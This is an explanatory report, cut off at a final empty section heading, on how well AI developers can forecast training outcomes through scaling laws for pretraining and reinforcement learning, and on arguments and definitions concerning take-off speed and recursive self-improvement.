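# How well AI developers understand learning dynamics and take-off speed

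## What would it mean to understand learning and take-off speed?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. They train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its output improves, rather than writing its abilities in by hand. *Learning dynamics* are how fast a single model improves over weeks or months of training, and which abilities it gains along the way. *Take-off speed* is how fast AI capabilities rise from one model to the next once AI does much of the work of AI research, so that each model may help to build its successor.

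*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that if AI speeds up its own development, capabilities may grow faster than safety research, and faster than companies and society can respond. This is one reason the subject matters outside the companies.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model begins as a large set of random numbers, called parameters, and at first its output is close to noise. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model processes a very large collection of text split into short pieces called tokens. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Loss* measures the error of these predictions and is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. After each batch of text, the software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

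*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 operations, a hundred trillion trillion, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Developers get few attempts at runs this large. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes how they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens, a run too expensive to repeat. The team first ran two pilots, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and used them to find faults rather than to predict scores.

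A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but cannot yet perform tasks reliably. Developers usually train it next on worked examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced this sequence on a small scale with chess. Their models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict the next move in human games, then learned from written-out lines of possible play, and then attempted puzzles. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers then tested the models on 1,480 puzzles that shared no board positions with the training data.

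A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like those 1,480 puzzles. *Downstream performance* is how well a trained model does on actual tasks, as opposed to its loss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, gives a model real code and a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

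Success at one stage does not reliably carry over to the next. *No Second Run* found that ranking models by their benchmark scores straight after pretraining does not give the same order as ranking them after later training. Good test scores also don't guarantee that a model's work is usable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in its research updates, *Notes*, in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. So a developer could predict a run's loss exactly and still be wrong about the model's benchmark scores, or predict the scores and be wrong about what the model is useful for.

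### Three grades of understanding

"Understanding" a process can mean quite different abilities. The weakest is the ability to extend a trend. A parent who marks a child's height on a door frame every birthday can guess next year's mark from the spacing of the last few. The guess is often good, but it doesn't require knowing how children grow, and a parent who kept extending the line would eventually predict a height of three metres. A good deal of AI forecasting works this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured a steady rise in the capability of the best models and extended it three years, to October 2028. They called the forecast naive because it takes no account of what drives the trend.

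Predicting a result from a fitted law before anyone has observed it takes more understanding than tracking results over time. A cook who times hens' eggs of many sizes can fit a rule that links weight to boiling time, and use it to work out the time for a goose egg without having boiled one. The rule relates the outcome to something the cook can vary, not just to the date. Similarly, a *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a training result, usually loss, to model size, data or compute. Shen and colleagues looked for a similar rule in their chess models. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the loss at the end of pretraining predicted the puzzle score after a given amount of RL. A developer can use such a relation to divide a budget between pretraining and RL without knowing why it holds.

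The strongest grade of understanding is knowing the mechanism. A cook who knows that an egg sets once enough heat has reached its middle, and that water boils at a lower temperature where the air is thin, can explain why the fitted rule works and predict that it will fail on a mountain. The rule alone gives no warning of that failure. *No Second Run* describes the equivalent problem in training. A forecast from small runs of increasing size depends on the assumption that only scale changes between runs, but in a real project the data, the model's design and the software may all change together.

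The difference between extrapolating a trend and understanding the mechanism behind it matters more for take-off than for an ordinary training run. In a take-off, AI systems would be doing work that people did before, which would change the process that produced the past trend. Extrapolation is least reliable when that process changes, and understanding the mechanism would be most useful then.

### What counts as a fair test

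Fitting a curve to known data is easy, so a fair test needs a forecast made in advance. The forecaster records the quantity, the date and the margin of error before the outcome occurs, then compares the forecast with the outcome. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as assuming that last year's trend continues, because otherwise the extra theory has not improved the prediction.

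Where no such record exists, analysts can imitate one. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a cut-off date, scored each curve on the later data, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. This penalises curves that fit the earlier data closely but predict the later data poorly. It is still weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand, because the analysts chose their curves and methods when the later data already existed.

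Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Good forecasting requires calibration, but calibration is not enough, because someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated yet cannot predict how any toss will land.

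### Good's argument and the meaning of "RSI"

The classic argument for an explosive take-off comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good left implicit that the process would repeat, with each machine designing a better successor.

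The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last. If every machine does research 10% faster than its predecessor, but the next improvement of the same size needs 20% more research, each round takes about 9% longer than the one before, and progress slows even though machines do all the work. If the two numbers are swapped, each round gets about 8% shorter. Good's premises do not determine which case holds. The loop can also stall if it lacks something that intelligence does not directly supply, such as chips for experiments.

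Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, as quoted by Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions. The forecast failed, but this shows little about Good's calibration, since a forecaster who says "more probable than not" may expect to be wrong nearly half the time. It also doesn't refute the argument about an intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens after such a machine exists.

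Later writers called the loop *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), a term that Cunningham and colleagues tentatively trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. Writers define it differently. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a machine-learning paper, defines RSI as a process in which an AI system "participates in modifying itself", keeps the changes and builds on them. An Anthropic essay reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, elsewhere also accepts a "prosaic" RSI, which he describes as "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

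These definitions differ enough that a headline announcing that RSI has begun could be true under one and false under another. RSI is already everyday practice under the machine-learning definition, but Anthropic, using its own definition, wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

This report uses RSI broadly to mean feedback in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and specifies the degree of help each time, from partial to fully autonomous. This definition leaves open whether the loop speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, for the stronger claim that AI is enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. As the arithmetic above shows, fully automating research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration.

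"Take-off speed" also has more than one definition. Under Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, which Cunningham quotes, take-off is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Anyone with economic statistics could check this. But AI might transform AI research well before the effects show up in world output, so the term here refers to how fast AI capabilities improve.

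### Two yardsticks for capability

Saying that capabilities rise quickly requires a scale to measure them on. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, because single benchmarks saturate too soon to cover a long period. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

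A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of known scores, so it can compare models that never took the same test. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

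Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, because a score means nothing in isolation but differences between models are meaningful. The index also assumes that one number can represent capability, which Ho and colleagues, who devised the method, admit is not the case. In their data, some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A specialised model can score low while excelling in its own field, and a developer can raise a score by optimising for the benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, built mostly on its own benchmarks. AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a third-party page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.

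The *time horizon* has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, introduced it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would, and its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it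 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons are less precise than their units suggest. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), noted that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

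The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and clearly specified and software can score them. Kwa reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and warns that there is no simple way to convert a time horizon into a research speed-up. Epoch AI observes that both time horizons and the ECI lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL works well, so both may overstate progress elsewhere.

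### Why training and take-off belong together

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three responses: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. Each response is the percentage change in the effect for a one percent change in its cause, and the strength of the loop is the product of the three. In their model, progress accelerates without outside help if that product is above one.

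Understanding training helps a developer predict how much capability a better algorithm will add, but not how much more research the company will get done with the more capable model. In an informal note on METR's website, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the paper, call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop. The strength of the loop is the product of the responses within it, so knowing one precisely doesn't remove the uncertainty from another. If the response of research to capability could be anywhere between 0.2 and 2, the strength of the loop is uncertain by a factor of ten, however well the developer can predict its next training run.

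## How accurately can developers predict the course of a training run?

Developers can forecast the final loss of a pretraining run well, sometimes from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, as long as little except scale changes between the smaller runs and the larger one. They started forecasting reinforcement learning more recently, and they extrapolate much less far when they do. Both kinds of forecast use scaling laws fitted to smaller or shorter runs.

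### Fitting a curve to small models

The basic procedure has changed little since 2020. A developer trains many small models, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text, and records the final loss of each. It then chooses a formula with a few adjustable constants and sets them to match the recorded losses as closely as possible. Finally, it puts the planned model's size into the formula to forecast that model's final loss.

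The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because a writer's next word can't always be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

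The team also trained Chinchilla, a large model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the penalty for finite model size is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, so the penalty for finite text is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Loss here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, compared with about 18% at the floor of 1.69.

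DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of compute to train. For Gopher, the formula gives penalties of 0.052 for limited size and 0.251 for limited text, and a total predicted loss of 1.99. This is worse than Chinchilla's because the shortage of text raises the loss more than the extra parameters lower it. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This was a real test of the formula because Gopher's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest in the team's fixed-budget experiments. But it tested whether the formula could predict which model would be better, not how accurately it predicted the loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they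 had only two comparable runs at that scale.

### Why the 2020 law gave different advice

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had fitted similar curves at OpenAI to models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell smoothly as a power law, with each doubling of the parameters multiplying it by about 0.95. They reached a different conclusion about size, that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. In their law, the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of text grows only as C^0.27.

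Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both model size and the amount of training text. The two laws' recommendations diverge further as compute grows. Given a thousand times more compute, a developer following the 2020 law would build a model 155 times larger and train it on 6.5 times more text. Under the 2022 law, the developer would make both about 32 times larger.

Developers acted on the earlier advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two laws directly at a budget of 10^21 operations by training one model near each recommended size. The 2.8-billion-parameter model finished with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter one.

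*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) examines why two careful teams disagreed. The researchers used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the 2020 result and then remove its peculiarities one at a time. On one of their two data sets, the reproduction gave an exponent of 0.86 for model size. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88, which they then adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates.

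In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left the model's last layer out of their compute count. That layer accounts for little of a large model's compute but most of the compute in the smallest models. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.70. They also gave every model the same warmup, an opening stretch in which the software gradually increases the size of its adjustments. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was about as long as the whole ideal run, or longer. Shortening the warmup lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the batch size and related settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.52, in line with the 2022 law.

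Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 law was better than the old one, but they were mistaken about why the old one was wrong. They blamed the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which adjustments shrink towards the end of a run. Porian and colleagues also tested this explanation and found that it accounted for very little of the error.

The problem did not show in how well the curves fit the data. R², a common measure of fit, equals 1 when a curve matches its data perfectly. On the same data set it was at least 0.994 at every stage, and it was 0.998 both when the exponent was 0.86 and when it was 0.52. The 2020 law described its experiments almost perfectly, but those experiments put small models at a greater disadvantage than large ones, and extrapolating from them extended that distortion to sizes that nobody had yet trained.

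### How Epoch AI corrected the 2022 constants

The 2022 law also had a flaw. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio of training text to model size by three methods. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the third, a fitted formula, gave about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 paper from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues explained the discrepancy. They did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 of the training runs from a chart, inferring each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula.

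| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α (model size) | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β (text) | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Penalty for finite size, Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite text, Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

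The two sets of constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but they imply different ways of splitting its compute between parameters and text. At a fixed compute budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less text. The extra parameters lower the loss in proportion to α times the size penalty, and the reduction in text raises it in proportion to β times the text penalty. The best split is where these two products are equal. With the published constants, they are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have a lower loss. With the corrected constants, both are about 0.028, so Chinchilla is already close to the best split.

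The 2022 team has confirmed that it mistakenly averaged the errors over its training runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop before it reached the best constants. Rounding made the problem worse, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The paper's range for one exponent, only 0.454 to 0.455, was a sign that something was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

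By then other researchers had used the constants to weigh the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, to estimate carbon footprints, and to choose the size of a small open model. Epoch AI lists these studies in *chinchilla scaling a replication attempt*, its web page about the re-analysis.

Correcting the constants does not make the formula reliable at any distance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a direct test of this.

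*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* fitted the formula to the smaller models in the 2022 data and used it to predict the larger ones, which had been held back. The formula describes the full data set well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models grew. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar result for another collection of runs, where the formula has an R² of 0.995 but its error far outside the fitted range is about three times its error inside it.

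Extrapolating from very small models is especially risky, as the 2020 law showed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic than earlier surveys. It found that even models with a few million parameters follow scaling laws when rigorously tuned, though it warns that developers must extrapolate these laws with care.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The most famous forecast of a frontier run appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula,

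L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. The formula has no separate terms for size and text. It doesn't need them if the developer increases both in a regular way as compute grows, because the two penalties then shrink together. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and the best split at each budget, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

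OpenAI fitted the curve to small models trained by the same method as GPT-4. It describes them as using "at most 10,000x less compute", which is ambiguous, but elsewhere it specifies that the models behind its forecasts used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results.

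The forecast was close. GPT-4 lies on the fitted curve in OpenAI's chart, and the company says the result had "high accuracy", though it gives no figure for the error. This is strong evidence that a developer with well-tuned methods can extrapolate loss across a thousandfold or greater increase in compute. It wasn't a fully fair test, because OpenAI published the forecast only after it had succeeded and didn't include a margin of error. Outsiders can't tell how many similar forecasts failed, if any did.

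Loss is also relatively easy to forecast because the floor can make up most of it. The floor accounts for 1.82 of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, so a forecaster who knew the floor but misjudged the rest by 20% would still be within 2% of the total. OpenAI's floor for code will be different, and the company did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-4's loss was above it. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on some coding problems, which is harder.

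### Training beyond the compute-optimal amount

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio optimises nothing else. Because smaller models are cheaper to run, many developers that expect heavy use train them on far more text than the 2022 law recommends, which researchers call over-training. SII and Xinxu AI, for example, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens, or almost 400 tokens per parameter.

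The corrected formula shows why this is attractive. Suppose a developer used the same amount of compute as Chinchilla's training run to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text. The size penalty would rise from 0.081 to 0.132 and the text penalty would fall from 0.075 to 0.045. The total loss would rise only from 1.97 to 1.99, and the model would need about a quarter of the compute for each token it writes.

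That calculation applies the formula at 320 tokens per parameter, far above the ratio it recommends. Experiments suggest that scaling laws still hold there. Researchers fitted laws to 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on various amounts of text, and used them to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the compute-optimal amount for its size. The formula fits poorly when models are trained on very little text for their size. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, five models had received fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar compute.

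### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) was a small part of training when OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecast, but it has grown quickly since. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The paper, by researchers from Meta and several universities, was the first large study of whether RL results are predictable. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip.

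They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and they repeated the measurement every 100 training steps. A pass rate cannot rise above 1, and theirs climbed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They therefore fitted an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s).

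R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is RL compute, and R_max is the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the pass rate rises. In the largest run, s was about 1.7, so doubling the compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 76% of its total gain, and doubling it again takes it to 91%.

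The team first tested design choices one at a time on a model with 8 billion parameters, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. To check each choice, they removed it from the recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate in the first half of the run and compared its predictions with the second half. The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 gave a ceiling of 0.645 for the pass rate, which levelled off near 0.65. The method also worked on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000.

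The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. The team also fitted a power law, the usual shape for pretraining, to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours. This gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with or without the early data.

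Three repetitions of the same recipe produced ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the team adopted a margin of error of ±0.02. Differences between recipes can be much larger. In one early comparison, doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that looked better at first had lower ceilings, so a developer who judged by early results alone would sometimes pick the worse one.

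These are good forecasts, but they extend only two or three times further in compute, whereas OpenAI's extended at least a thousand times further. They also start from the first half of the run itself, so a developer must use 50,000 GPU-hours before predicting the results of the next 50,000. A flattening curve is also probably easier to extend than one that is still climbing. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find laws that cover RL across different model sizes, amounts of pretraining and training data.

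Shen and colleagues took up part of that work with their chess models. Most of their RL runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they fitted only the climbing part of the curve, where each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed amount to the score. That amount was larger for models with more pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best-performing splits between pretraining and RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining also led to faster gains from RL, but this is still far from frontier scale.

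In another follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both S-shaped and straight-line curves to RL runs on models of 12 and 14 billion parameters and tested them against later training. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. They also trained two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on identical mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A curve fitted to one model may therefore fail to predict how another will develop, even with the same training data.

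*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) studies RL outside language models, in a game-like environment called Craftax. It fitted laws for the best model size, data size and settings, which proved accurate when checked at 10 to 100 times more compute. However, the best achievable results did not follow a single straight line (on logarithmic scales) throughout training. The paper argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments. Unlike in pretraining, where the text stays the same whatever the model does, a model in RL learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves.

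### What has to stay fixed

For only scale to change between the small runs and the large one, they must at least use the same kind of model. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that they need 2.2 to 6.7 times more text than the 2022 law recommends. As they grow, their loss falls at a similar rate to that of token-by-token models, but a developer who used the old constants would get the wrong budget.

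Predictions also depend on the training data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite others' work in which higher-quality text lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues caution that some of their constants depend on the token vocabulary, so a developer who splits text into tokens differently cannot reuse those constants. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that made less than one full pass through the data, and it has no term for repetition. A developer who runs short of new text and repeats the same text several times needs a different formula.

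Some training settings have to be adjusted to suit the model's size. Porian and colleagues' results show that a developer who uses the same warmup and batch size for all models will get a smooth curve with the wrong slope. OpenAI put much of its effort on GPT-4 into training methods that behave predictably at every scale, because tuning the largest run by trial and error was not feasible. Its forecast for GPT-4 therefore tested those methods as much as the formula used to make it.

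Even with all this under control, the true relation may not be the straight line that Hoffmann and colleagues' law assumes. They saw a slight curve in their results, and lines fitted to their smallest, middle and largest runs gave different best model sizes. They warned that they might still be overestimating how large a model should be. The general advice to increase size and text together is more reliable than the exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this to the two exponents being nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant as budgets grow.

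Predictions about RL depend on even more conditions staying fixed. Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to one model and one set of training problems, with test problems drawn from the same source. The training recipe must also be stable. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers ran over the length limit, and a smooth early curve doesn't rule out such a breakdown. They also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because early results often strayed from the curve.

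In practice, training recipes change often. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that openly available models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked the estimates against newer models. The estimates held up well on four of six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics, newer models beat the estimated scores more often than the estimates implied they would, so the same compute was producing higher scores than before and the old curves needed refitting.

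### What the companies no longer publish

The 2020 and 2022 papers came from frontier developers and included formulas, constants, model sizes and token counts, so outsiders could find the mistakes. With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its chart of the loss forecast shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can see that the curve fits but cannot recover the absolute compute or apply the curve to another model. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI also released no details of how it trained o1, the series that showed how much large-scale RL could add.

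This makes it hard to know how good the leading developers' forecasts are today. They may have private scaling laws for RL that are as good as the public ones for pretraining, or they may rely on short extrapolations like those of Khatri and colleagues. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A public register would show failed forecasts as well as successful ones.

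## Is there a theory that explains the fitted curves?

Nobody has derived a frontier model's scaling law from first principles, although researchers can now calculate one exponent for small models trained on small text datasets. The exponent sets how quickly loss falls as a developer adds parameters or text. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

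Many different mechanisms produce power laws, so a theory that predicts only that the curve is a power law has little support. A stronger theory would derive the right exponent from something researchers can measure separately, such as a property of the text, and would predict when the law will stop holding.

### The dimension of the data

The oldest of the main candidates comes from Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Suppose a network must learn a smooth curve that relates one input to one output, and approximates it with straight segments. Twice as many segments means that each is half as long. The gap between a short segment and a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the segment's length, so the error falls to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. With two inputs the network has to tile a surface, and it needs four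 times as many tiles to halve their width. With d inputs it needs 2^d times as many. If the number of tiles is proportional to the number of parameters N, then

loss above the floor ∝ N^(−4/d).

For real data, d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary after the network discards what is irrelevant to its task. An image may have thousands of pixels but a much lower dimension in this sense. Sharma and Kaplan measured d without using the scaling law. They recorded the numbers in a trained network's last layer for thousands of inputs and compared each input's distance to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The two distances tend to be almost equal when the dimension is high.

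The theory did well in controlled tests. Sharma and Kaplan generated data with random "teacher" networks whose output depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. The dimension implied by the exponent, 4/α, closely matched the measured dimension, and it also matched for a simple image classifier. The theory correctly predicted how the exponent would change when they replaced the squared error with other powers of the error, which they could not have predicted from a fitted curve alone.

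Language models fit the theory less well. The 2020 scaling law's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. They point out that 4/d is strictly speaking a minimum for the exponent, because data with a simple structure can be easier to learn. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it does make the theory a poor forecasting tool. With a dimension of 90, the formula predicts that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 3%, but the actual figure was about 5%. The real mismatch may be larger, since the theory describes loss above the floor and the 2020 exponent describes total loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponent of 0.348, which allows for a floor, would imply a dimension of only about 11.

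Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of training data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). More examples leave smaller gaps for the network to fill, and the exponent is again inversely proportional to d. The relationship held for data from teacher networks but was "less clear" on standard image datasets. They also found that changing the images or adding noise strongly affected the exponent, while merging the categories into broader ones did not. This supports the idea that the structure of the input data affects the exponent, even if d alone does not capture that structure.

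### Skills in order of frequency

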